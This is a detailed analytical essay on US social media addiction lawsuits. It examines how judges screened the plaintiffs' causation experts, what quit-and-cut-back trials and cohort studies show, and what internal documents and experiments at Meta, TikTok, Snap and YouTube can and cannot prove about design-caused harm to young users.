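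The people who make posts also respond to ranking. If engagement ranking rewards angry or extreme posts, creators have a reason to make more of them, and those posts then appear in everyone's feeds, including the chronological feeds of a control group. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm's long-term effect could therefore be larger than their estimates. An experiment on a few thousand people misses this effect because creators have no reason to change their habits for so small an audience. A company could estimate it better by changing the ranking for everyone in one country and comparing that country with similar ones. Outside researchers with a browser extension cannot run such a test, and companies seldom publish the tests they run.

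## Expert testimony that design can harm young users

Most of the research that the plaintiffs' experts relied on measures how much people use social media, not how any one feature affects them. Partly for that reason, the companies asked Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, before the first trial there, to exclude eleven of these experts. On September 22, 2025, Kuhl let ten of them testify, some with limits, and excluded one.

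The plaintiffs offered all eleven as experts on general causation, not on any particular plaintiff.

### How a California judge screens experts

Jurors cannot easily tell a sound statistical argument from an unsound one, so a judge reviews an expert's reasoning before the jury hears it. California's standard comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small dental implant maker wanted an expert to testify that it had lost enormous future profits. The California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude an opinion if experts in the field could not reasonably rely on its source material, if the material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative.

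The court also said that judges may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific disputes. The *Sargon* test is meant only to keep out "clearly invalid and unreliable expert opinion", so an opinion that passes it can still be wrong.

Two later appeals show how this works for general causation. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for the lymphoma that killed his father, a railway worker. His expert calculated that exposure like the father's would cause roughly three or four extra cancers per 1,000 people. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study had linked diesel exhaust to this particular cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert does not need a study that states his conclusion. It reasoned that epidemiology finds associations, and a qualified person has to judge whether they are causal.

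In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on what looks like better evidence. In a large, randomized trial, patients taking a diabetes drug were hospitalized for heart failure more often than patients taking a placebo. But the researchers had warned that this unexpected result might be a false positive, and the expert admitted it could have been chance. He also disregarded other human studies that found no association, and used animal studies he was not qualified to assess.

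An expert with many imperfect studies can do better than an expert with one excellent trial, if they deal honestly with the results that don't fit. This favored the social media plaintiffs, whose experts had many imperfect studies.

### The demand to separate features from content

The companies' main objection applied to every expert. They argued that, because of Section 230, an expert who cannot separate the harm done by features from the harm done by posts cannot help the jury.

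Kara Bagot, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, gave the companies their best evidence. Their lawyer asked whether she knew of any study that had shown two groups the same posts but with different features. She could not name one, and explained that the content is "sort of intertwined with the features". The lawyer's question was scientifically right, because such an experiment would come close to measuring the direct effect of a feature.

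Kuhl thought it was the wrong question for deciding whether Bagot could testify. A plaintiff only has to show that design harmed her, so an expert may say that content can also do harm. Kuhl rejected the companies' but-for test for immunity here and again in K.G.M.'s case that November.

Kuhl also thought the companies were asking general causation experts to do the jury's work. Jurors often have to divide emotional harm among several causes. Her example was an employee who blames her depression on being fired when she was also going through a divorce. Kuhl conceded that separating design from content "may not be an easy task", but she thought it was the same kind of task.

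These two reasons are persuasive, but Kuhl's reading of the research is less so. Many of the studies found that heavier users had worse mental health whatever they viewed. She wrote that this tends to suggest the harm is "content neutral" and comes from design features common to all the platforms.

A study that links app use to illness but did not record content cannot rule out content as the cause. Suppose that 10 of every 100 light users and 50 of every 100 heavy users see a lot of harmful posts. Seeing them raises a person's risk of illness from 10% to 20%, and nothing else about the app affects anyone's health. Then 11 of every 100 light users and 15 of every 100 heavy users become ill. A researcher who recorded only hours of use would report a link between use and illness, even though the harmful posts caused the entire difference between the two groups.

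An endless feed might have caused the extra hours, and if it did, Kuhl's rulings would let a jury blame the feed. But the researcher in this example also did not record why people stayed. The studies are evidence that using a platform can be harmful, and a plaintiff needs other evidence to show that a particular feature caused the harm.

### How the main experts reached their opinions

Anna Lembke, who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford, drew on her work with patients. She identifies addiction by what she calls the four Cs: loss of control, compulsion, craving, and continued use despite bad consequences. She also looks for withdrawal and for tolerance, which means needing more to get the same effect. The companies argued that these criteria would label anyone with a hobby an addict. When their lawyer described a man who runs every other day and gets irritable when work stops him, Lembke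 said she would not diagnose him because nothing suggested that his running was out of control or harming him.

Lembke also testified that a particular kind of video draws people to YouTube, but that "the medium will overtake the significance of the content itself", and they end up watching things they never meant to watch. This is a plausible clinical observation, and it describes how a feature could matter more as a habit gets worse. But people who come to an addiction clinic are unusual, and a doctor cannot tell from their stories what they would have done on a version of YouTube without autoplay. The companies objected that no study had measured how much dopamine social media releases, but Kuhl let Lembke reason by analogy from other addictions.

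Bagot reviewed the research on features, brain development and compulsive use. She relied partly on cross-sectional studies, which measure use and symptoms at the same time and so cannot show which came first. She defended using them by saying that a double-blind trial of social media is impossible because people know whether they are using it. Kuhl accepted the explanation, noting that Bagot had also used stronger kinds of study. The explanation is limited, though, because researchers can randomly assign people to quit without blinding them, and a company can turn off a feature for randomly chosen users without telling them they are in a test.

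Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician who edits a leading medical journal, mainly reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The companies found a 2019 editorial in which he wrote that "content drives any observed effects". Kuhl read this as a criticism of studies that count only screen time, and saw no conflict with Christakis's present view that features also cause harm. That reading is generous, because the sentence is close to the companies' own position. A jury might well care about it, but under *Sargon* an expert's past statements are a matter for cross-examination.

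Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, works with large national surveys of teenagers. She combined evidence from trends over time, correlations, studies that follow the same people, and experiments. Her data cover many more people than Lembke's or Bagot's, but they are less informative about design because her main measure is hours of use.

Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, published a study with Maza and colleagues in 2023 in which 169 adolescent students had yearly brain scans while they waited for social feedback. The brains of those who habitually checked social media became more responsive over time to the prospect of feedback, while the other students' brains became less responsive. Telzer calls her evidence "content agnostic", and it is more relevant to likes and notifications than a count of hours is. But a change in brain activity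 is not an illness, and students who check constantly may differ in other ways. Telzer told the New York Times that the study could not support a causal claim. She testified that better studies had since persuaded her that social media can cause depression.

The companies objected that most of these experts grouped all the apps together. They argued that their sites were too different to treat as one thing in research, according to the Law.com report *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Christakis replied that doctors warn people about cigarettes without testing every brand. Kuhl found that the companies had offered no adequate evidence of relevant differences, but left them free to present such evidence at trial. She also found that they had misquoted witnesses, including by attributing to Telzer a sentence she never said in the YouTube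 video they cited.

### The expert Kuhl excluded

Lotte Rubaek is a Danish psychologist who treats children who injure themselves. She had served on Meta's panel of experts on suicide and self-injury, and the plaintiffs wanted her to testify that the design of social media can lead to self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

Kuhl did not doubt that Rubaek could diagnose a patient and identify what had contributed to that patient's injuries. But Rubaek had not researched how platform features affect young people in general or thoroughly reviewed others' research. The plaintiffs also could not point to a method that led from her observations to her conclusion. For instance, she had said that likes and follower counts encourage teenagers to post more and stay longer. That may be true, but it does not explain how likes would cause self-harm.

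Kuhl limited the testimony of some of the other experts. Bagot could not testify about what the companies intended, and Gary Goldfield, who had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, could not say what the companies "knew or should have known". Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering leader, could testify as an expert that features such as endless scroll encourage excessive use, but not that excessive use makes people ill. Those two claims are separate steps in the plaintiffs' causal chain, and the plaintiffs need different witnesses for each.

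### From an association to a cause

Several of the experts used a method named after Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture, he listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal.

| Factor | Question | How it applies to social media use |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more illness do heavy users have? | Usually a little more |
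| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Many find a link, but some find none |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one distinctive illness? | No; the experts list depression, anxiety, eating disorders and others |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In some studies that follow children for years |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | Teenagers who report more hours are more often depressed |
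| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Lost sleep is the clearest |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what else is known? | US teenagers' depressive symptoms rose in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread |
| Experiment | Do people improve when exposure falls? | Slightly, in some trials |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Gambling can become compulsive |

The factors help because an association can arise without the exposure causing the illness. It might be due to chance, which is less likely if many separate studies agree. Unhappy teenagers might go online more, so it matters whether the use came before the unhappiness. Trouble at home might cause both, and random assignment is the best protection against that. After considering these possibilities, an expert judges whether causation is the best remaining explanation. No formula converts the nine factors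 into a probability, and Hill did not think a causal claim had to satisfy all of them.

Twenge concluded that social media meets every factor. The companies complained that she had not said how much weight she gave each one, which was one of the faults in *Onglyza*. Kuhl replied that an expert needs to weigh the factors explicitly if some point the other way or if the judge finds her reasoning on some unreliable, and neither was true here. Oddly, this means that an expert who admits that specificity is weak has to explain more than one who says that every factor fits. Her claim that specificity is met looks doubtful when the same experts blame social media for so many conditions.

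The companies also objected that the experts considered all these conditions together. They cited a federal case about acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol), in which a judge had rejected an analysis that combined autism, attention-deficit disorder and other conditions. Kuhl found that case different, partly because its plaintiffs claimed only two disorders, while the plaintiffs before her claimed a wide range of mental and emotional harm. Combining conditions is reasonable for asking whether social media can harm mental health at all, but it is less helpful to a plaintiff who needs evidence about a specific condition, such as anorexia.

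### How the federal court compares

Judge Gonzalez Rogers applies Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which appears stricter than *Sargon*. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has expressly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Appeals courts reportedly disagree about how closely judges must examine an expert's factual basis before leaving the matter to jurors. The Supreme Court declined to take up that question in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp.* in May 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The petitioner counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that require the judge to decide first.

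In practice, Gonzalez Rogers reached a result similar to Kuhl's and admitted much of the plaintiffs' general causation testimony. She restated part of her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Like Kuhl, she did not think it decisive that the psychiatric manuals omit social media addiction. She noted that the American manual dates from 2013 and that the American Psychiatric Association has since defined the term. She also declined to distinguish between "addictive", "problematic" and "compulsive" use, because researchers and the companies' own documents use them interchangeably.

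In February 2026 the judge also refused to block six experts on school disruption and costs in the Kentucky school district's case (Eslinger, 2026, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). On March 30 she barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children, though she allowed some testimony about content (Daily Journal, 2026, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*). The case settled in May, so no jury heard it under those rulings.

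In an article summarized in Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), three defense lawyers criticized the decision to admit the general causation experts. They think the judge let the jury decide questions of reliability that the amended Rule 702 requires a judge to answer. The companies had argued, among other things, that the experts had not reliably connected their opinions to specific features.

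In a baby food case in the same federal district, the plaintiffs said that lead and arsenic in the food had caused autism and attention-deficit disorder. Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* explains why their experts failed under Rule 702. The experts had no studies of whether any food causes these conditions, so they extrapolated from studies of lead and arsenic from other sources. The social media experts have stronger support for saying that using the platforms can cause harm, because researchers have studied that exposure directly, but they are also extrapolating when they say that a particular feature causes harm.

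The states' case against Meta requires even more extrapolation, because Gonzalez Rogers limited the claims that depended on harmful design to three groups of features: those that alter a person's appearance, those that restrict time on the platform, and Instagram's option to hold several accounts. An expert's general opinion that Instagram can cause depression is very weak evidence of the effect of having a second account.

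### Trials in which people quit or cut back

The best evidence that social media use affects mental health comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to limit or stop their use. Hunt and colleagues had some students limit their use of three apps (*No More FOMO*, 2018). Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). A larger team led by Allcott later reported similar experiments on Facebook and Instagram (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025).

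| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | 143 US undergraduates | Used Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for at most 10 minutes a day each, for 3 weeks | Less loneliness and depression |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | About 1,700 US adults | Left Facebook for 4 weeks | Well-being up 0.09 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | 19,857 Facebook users | Left Facebook for 6 weeks | Emotional state up 0.06 SD |
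| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | 15,585 Instagram users | Left Instagram for 6 weeks | Emotional state up 0.04 SD |

The two largest experiments found the smallest of the effects quantified in the table. An improvement of 0.04 standard deviations is far too small for an average person to notice. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which fits the plaintiffs' case, but the researchers called that analysis exploratory. People in the comparison groups also left the platform for the first week, so the figures measure the benefit of five more weeks away.

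Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Twenge responds that duration matters. She told Kuhl's court that people who reduce their use for two weeks or more become less lonely and less depressed. A one-day break plausibly would not help, and might even make a habitual user feel worse. But someone who separates short trials from long ones after seeing the results can find a pattern by chance.

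All these participants also knew they had quit, and many could probably guess what the researchers expected, which may exaggerate the benefit. Other features of the trials may hide it, since most participants were not ill to begin with, their friends stayed online, and none of the trials in the table studied children.

Someone who leaves Instagram loses the endless feed, notifications, ranking, diet videos and messages from friends all at once. If she feels better, the experiment cannot show which of these had been hurting her.

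Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, which created a natural experiment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that got it earlier and later, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers thought the likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with other students. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm young people's mental health. Because Facebook did not introduce its news feed until September 2006 or the like button until 2009, the study also suggests that a network could do so without most of the features in the lawsuits. The later features may have made the harm worse, but this study cannot show by how much.

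### Studies that follow children over time

Surveys taken at a single point in time find links of very different sizes between social media use and well-being. Christakis cited a federal survey of high school students in which frequent users of social media were 35 percent more likely to report persistent sadness. Even if the whole difference were causal, the formula for specific causation would attribute only 26 percent of the sadness among frequent users to social media. Twenge discussed a 2019 paper by Orben and Przybylski that reported a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, so hours accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in well-being. Orben and Przybylski thought this too small to matter, while Twenge pointed out that the correlation was in the direction she would expect.

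In cohort studies, researchers question the same children repeatedly. Nagata and colleagues (2025) used data on 11,876 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start. When a child's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. This counts against the companies' argument that depression leads children to use social media more, although the association was small and something else in a child's life could have changed at the same time. Coyne and colleagues (2020) followed 500 adolescents for eight years and found no such link between a person's hours on social media and their later depression or anxiety.

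Hours of screen time may be the wrong measure. Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied 4,285 children from the national cohort that Nagata used, and asked about signs of compulsive use, such as being unable to cut back. Nearly a third reported more of these signs as they got older, and their risk of suicidal behavior was 2.14 times that of children who reported few. Total screen time did not predict suicidal behavior.

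This is the strongest published support for the plaintiffs' idea that compulsive use is more closely associated with illness than time spent is. It also answers the objection that "addiction" is only a harsh word for heavy use. If the whole association were causal, the relative risk of 2.14, just above the threshold of 2, would mean that compulsive use accounted for 53 percent of the suicidal behavior in that group. But the association may well not be entirely causal, because children who are already struggling may also lose control of their phone use, and the last questions about compulsive use were asked in the same year as those about suicide. The researchers also did not ask which features had made it hard to stop.

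Official reviews differ partly because they address different questions. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research does not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population, and the defense cited their report repeatedly. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Both can be right about the same evidence. A parent or a regulator may reasonably act on the Surgeon General's doubt, but a plaintiff can't win a case with it. Telzer also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the associations between adolescents' use and well-being "inconclusive". Kuhl left that for the companies to raise on cross-examination.

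### Studies that change one feature

A few experiments come closer to what the companies' lawyer asked Bagot for. Kleemans and colleagues (2018) showed 144 girls aged 14 to 18 Instagram photos of other girls. Some saw the originals, and others saw versions in which the researchers had smoothed the skin and slimmed the bodies. The girls who saw the altered photos felt worse about their own bodies. Since the pictures otherwise matched, the alteration is the likely cause.

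Drew Cingel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, cited this work, and the companies replied that it concerns looking at other people's altered pictures, not using a filter. They are right about the experiment, but many such pictures are made with filters that companies supply, and Kuhl thought that *Lemmon* allows liability for a tool that adds to a user's picture. The study measured the girls' feelings just after they saw the photos, so it does not show whether the effect lasts long enough to contribute to an eating disorder.

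Fitz and colleagues (2019) ran a two-week trial of notifications with 237 smartphone users. People whose notifications arrived in three batches a day felt better and more in control of their phones than people who got them as usual. They still received the messages, only later, so the trial changed the timing much more than the content. People who got no notifications saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something, which counts against the view that having no notifications is safest. The participants were not a group of adolescent patients, and the trial covered every app on the phone.

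These experiments make it plausible that a filter or the timing of an alert affects how people feel, but neither measured illness or changed the ranking objective. The trials that did change feed rankings found no average improvement in well-being.

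## What internal documents prove

A social media company can run experiments that outside researchers cannot, such as turning off a feature or changing a ranking weight for a random group of teenagers and following them for months. A few of the internal records in these lawsuits come from such experiments, but most are targets, surveys and messages between colleagues, which are evidence on different questions.

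Much of the public material is in the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*. The school districts' lawyers chose the quotations and shortened many of them, and redactions hide most of TikTok's figures. Meta has called the quotations cherry-picked.

That complaint is sometimes fair. To rebut Meta's argument that content does the harm, the districts quote a study as finding that its results "cannot be attributed solely to the content of the post". The districts cite the same exhibit again 73 pages later, and there it is identifiable as a well-known 2014 experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Researchers changed how many positive and negative posts people saw and measured how emotional their own posts became. Because the experiment varied the content of the feed, it does little to separate the effects of design from those of content. The effects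 were also tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower.

The documents are easier to weigh when sorted by what they can establish:

| Document | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and ranking records | What the company was trying to increase, and why it chose a design | Whether the design hurt anyone |
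| Surveys, warnings and messages about harm | That the company knew of a danger and should have warned people | Whether the users would have been well without the product |
| Experiments | What changed when the company changed something | Whether the same is true of this plaintiff |

Of a company's internal documents, only those reporting experiments bear directly on whether its product causes harm. A target for time spent doesn't show whether Instagram made anyone ill, because the company could have set the same target either way. An employee who wrote that Instagram was hurting teenagers may have been right, but she could not observe how those teenagers would have fared without it. An experiment uses a comparison group to estimate this.

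### Targets and ranking records

The evidence that the companies pursued engagement is strong. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed at his deposition that a 2016 document set a goal of raising time spent by 12 percent. Instagram's later targets were 40 minutes a day per daily user in 2023 and 46 in 2026. One employee wrote that the ranking algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as much as for anyone else. Larry Birnbaum, an algorithm expert whom Meta hired and later withdrew, did not dispute that Meta's ranking systems use engagement objectives.

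"Stay duration" was a top-level metric at TikTok, and the districts' brief cites a document that gives retention and stay duration as the main goal of TikTok's recommendation system. YouTube planned to "increase habitual users". Its best-known target, a billion hours of viewing a day, was never secret. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) describes how YouTube set that target in 2012 and reached it in 2016. In 2023, Snap began selling users a way to restore a lost Streak, so it earns money directly from their wish to keep one going.

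Meta's best answer to the claim that it would never accept less use is that it has sometimes done so for something it considered better. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. He said he expected time on Facebook to fall, and that research linked such exchanges to well-being.

Facebook had to measure how meaningful interactions were by counting things like comments and reactions. An employee later complained that the system gave an angry reaction four times the weight of a like, although Zuckerberg had suggested that people use the angry reaction to show they disliked a post. A comment from someone who hated a post could also bring that post a larger audience. An internal presentation on Instagram reported that "meaningful interactions" were closely associated with sexually suggestive posts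 and hate speech. This correlation concerns content, and it shows a poor choice of measure more clearly than it shows an injury.

Records of particular decisions are more useful to plaintiffs than records of general targets. In August 2020 Meta considered making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. It had estimated that this would prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching it. The growth team objected that Instagram would lose about 2.2 percent of its daily teenage users over five years. Meta did not launch it that year, and one employee later wrote that "the growth impact was too high".

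If that account of the decision is accurate, the growth target was a but-for cause of the design. Plaintiffs usually find this link between an objective and a feature hard to prove. A girl who then received messages from a stranger would still have to show that a private account would have kept him away and that his messages made her ill.

Ranking engineers worked under a similar tradeoff. According to the brief, a technical document allowed ranking changes to reduce a safety measure by up to 0.24 percent for teenagers, but only 0.1 percent for users in general. Birnbaum found it "intuitively plausible" that this rule protected teenagers less than it should. A jury could treat the rule as evidence of carelessness without knowing whether anyone was harmed under it.

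### Research that showed a danger

Meta studied what it called "problematic use" for years:

| Year | People surveyed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users | 55% had mild problematic use and 3.1% severe |
| 2019 | 42,000 Facebook users in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
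| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries, on Facebook and Instagram | About 20% felt they had little ability to control their use of Instagram |

Meta published the 3.1 percent figure as an upper bound on problematic use in the United States. The districts call that claim false because the figure leaves out mild cases. The two sides partly disagree about how severe a problem must be to count, but "upper bound" is hard to defend when Meta's own researchers had counted another 55 percent as mild cases. The rise from 3.1 to 12.5 percent does not show that the problem quadrupled, because the researchers had rewritten the questions and surveyed more countries.

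The 2019 survey of teenagers produced the most alarming numbers. Of those who had felt down, sad or depressed, 10 percent said the feeling had started on Instagram, as did 6 percent of those who had wanted to kill themselves. Meta published these results only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked them in 2021. The answers should worry a company, but they are much weaker as evidence of cause, because teenagers can remember where a feeling started but cannot tell whether they would have had it anyway.

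Some of Meta's data was logged on phones rather than self-reported. In one analysis, 43.3 percent of weekly teenage users opened Instagram at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m. Among teenagers who spent at least 25 minutes on it every night, over a third of that use came in sessions that began within five minutes of a notification. This fits the plaintiffs' account of lost sleep very well, but it overstates the notifications' effect if some of these teenagers were already awake and about to open the app anyway. Meta could have measured the effect by withholding night notifications from a random half of them.

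In 2021 TikTok's safety staff wrote that compulsive use was "rampant" and that it "correlates with a slew of negative mental effects", including anxiety. "Correlates" does not mean "causes", though lawyers tend to remember "rampant". A Snap document described infinite scroll and autoplay as "unhealthy gaming mechanics" and noted that users found Streaks stressful. The YouTube document that the districts quote on this point is milder. It mentions "growing concerns" that too much screen time stunts teenagers' development, which might only refer to concerns reported in the news.

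The most quotable document is a chat in which a Meta researcher wrote "IG is a drug" and either the same researcher or a colleague added "We're basically pushers". A jury will surely remember it. The writers knew the product and its users, but their messages, whether jokes or confessions, don't measure the product's effect on those users.

Internal documents help prove the knowledge that a failure-to-warn claim requires. They can also support punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Despicable conduct in conscious disregard of people's safety can count as malice, but evidence of such conduct does not establish that the company caused a particular girl's depression.

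### What former employees add

Former employees can explain the reasons for a company's decisions, which memos often omit. Joshua Simons, a research scientist at Facebook from 2018 to 2022, testified that teams earned bonuses for significantly raising engagement. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who led safety and well-being at Instagram, said it was generally hard to make safety changes that might affect growth. Another researcher said colleagues laughed when she first suggested returning to a chronological feed.

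Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a contractor there from 2019 to 2021, was the states' first witness when their trial against Meta opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. He testified that Meta did not use its safety research to improve its products, contrary to its public statements, according to the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). As an example, he said engineers' good ideas for keeping eating disorder posts away from young users were "whittled down to a little pebble" after review.

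This is good evidence of Meta's priorities and of whether it misled the public. It does little to prove that design, rather than content, caused an injury, because the engineers were trying to keep certain posts away from people. Judge Kuhl had set a similar limit in her court, allowing Béjar to discuss excessive use but not illness.

Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, conceded in his opening statement that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on its apps, but he asked the jury to look at the company's efforts to improve. He said much of the lawsuit came down to government lawyers and their witnesses saying they would have made those efforts "a little differently". This defense uses the same research the states relied on, because a company that did not care would hardly have surveyed so many users. The defense is weaker where researchers recommended a change and managers rejected it out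 of concern for growth.

The jury never decided between these accounts. Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

### The companies' own experiments

The public record contains few company experiments with results, and fewer that measured how people felt:

| Test | What changed | Result | Missing from the public account |
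|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranked feed | Ranking replaced chronological order | 40% more time in the app each day | Design, sample and any effect on health |
| Project Daisy, 2020 | Instagram hid like counts | Less comparison of likes; time spent down 0.29% | Sample and size of the effect on comparison |
| Project Mercury pilot, 2020 | People stopped using Facebook for a week | Less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison | Sample and size of the effects |
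| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Teenagers had to enter a passcode to continue | Use down from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day | Any effect on health |

The ranked-feed result supports the claim that ranking increases use, and the increase is large. But more time on the app does not necessarily mean compulsive use, as with Snapchat's Spotlight.

Project Daisy is the most informative of the four. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced in 2019 that the company would test hiding the number of likes on posts. Meta's researchers found that hiding likes significantly reduced how often both teenagers and adults compared them, and made users less likely to feel worse about themselves. It also cut advertising revenue by 1 percent. Meta shelved the change, then released it in 2021 as a setting that users had to find and turn on, which only 0.72 percent did at first.

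This comes close to an experiment that keeps the posts the same and changes the features, which Kara Bagot could not name when the companies' lawyer questioned her at her deposition. The companies' argument that nobody can separate features from content is therefore weaker than it seemed then.

Like counts are among the hardest features to sue over because the Ninth Circuit treats displaying them as the platform's speech. Daisy also measured social comparison, not illness. And if hiding the counts reduced time spent by only 0.29 percent, visible counts do not seem to keep the average user online much longer. They may affect users' feelings more than their time online.

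### Project Mercury

Meta designed Project Mercury in late 2019 with Nielsen, a market research company. The researchers planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who used the apps as usual. They would combine surveys with records from the apps and participants' phones. They thought their design was much better than those of outside studies.

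In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project, saying that bad press about the company had biased the participants' answers. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters in November 2025 that the method had been flawed. Some staff doubted Meta's explanation at the time. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

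Meta's objection is reasonable, and it applies to every trial in which people know they have quit. But it is a better reason to improve the study than to stop it. The researchers could have asked people beforehand what they thought of Facebook and checked whether only those who distrusted it felt better. They could also have looked at sleep or night-time phone use, which depend less on opinion, and they were already planning to collect phone data.

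The common claim that Meta buried proof that Facebook causes depression goes too far. Meta's own researchers worked with academics on the much larger deactivation experiments that Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, which found very small effects in the same direction as Mercury's. Publishing the pilot would probably have added little to what is now known about the size of the effect. Like other trials of quitting, the pilot also could not have shown which part of Facebook was responsible.

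Mercury is stronger evidence of what Meta knew. Even if the pilot was flawed, it gave managers reason to think there might be a problem. That December, in written answers to the Senate, the company said it could not determine whether greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The districts call this a lie. Their account of the pilot does not mention teenage girls, so the answer may have been narrowly accurate about Mercury. It is harder to reconcile with the 2019 research, in which young people openly blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression.

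### When a safety test measures only use

TikTok's screen-time tests mainly measured whether a safety tool would reduce use of the app. In one test of a tool for minors, stay duration was a "guardrail metric", a number the change must not worsen, and the report noted no significant difference. Another document stated that the goal was "not to reduce time spent".

The figures for the 60-minute prompt come from filings in Kentucky's lawsuit that NPR could read in 2024 because of a faulty redaction. TikTok replied that the state had cherry-picked quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

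A fall of a minute and a half shows that the prompt hardly worked, which embarrasses a company that had advertised it. But it also makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that a reminder would have saved her, because she has to explain why reminders did so little for other teenagers. She would do better to propose a stricter limit, like the one ByteDance had in China, where its app Douyin capped verified users under 14 at 40 minutes a day and shut them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. That proves that a strict limit was technically possible, but comparing the two countries' apps cannot show whether it made Chinese children healthier.

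### Experiments that nobody ran

Snap appears to have done the least research on harm. Morgan Hammerstrom, who led its user research, could not recall her team asking about mental health in any survey or interview across thousands of projects. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, testified that he had never commissioned research on whether Snapchat endangered young people.

Meta did more, but avoided at least one obvious test. In 2021 it was preparing "Take a Break", which prompts people to stop after 20 minutes. The team wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users. Managers would not allow the test because they considered the default a "one-way door", meaning that removing it after launch would look bad. Meta predicted that less than 1 percent of teenagers would use the optional version, and adoption was 0.45 percent.

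A company's failure to test for harm can help prove negligence, because a careful company might well have checked whether a product used by millions of children was hurting them. But it cannot show what the test would have found. Suppose managers who privately believe a feature is harmful avoid testing it 80 percent of the time, and managers who believe it is harmless avoid testing it 60 percent of the time, because tests are expensive and might leak. A juror who starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that the managers believed the feature was harmful should raise that estimate only to 57 percent on learning that there was no test. The estimate also concerns only what the managers believed, not whether the feature was in fact harmful.

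Litigation discourages companies from studying whether their products cause harm. A company that finds harm creates evidence for the next plaintiff, while one that finds no harm will struggle to convince anybody. The law only partly corrects for this. Ignorance is not a complete defense, because a plaintiff can win a failure-to-warn claim by showing that the company *should* have known of a danger. But she also has to prove causation, and there the absence of data helps the company. Jurors in California may infer that evidence a party deliberately hid or destroyed was unfavorable to that party, but they can't apply that rule to an experiment the company never ran. The most damaging documents come from Meta, probably in part because it employed the most researchers.

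Lawyers can also shape research before it begins. Meta's 2023 study of teenagers' use began only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation", and one employee wanted to avoid a catchy name in case the study leaked. Attorney-client privilege normally lets companies keep legal advice out of court. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that the privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. She relied on an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta described the exchanges as routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

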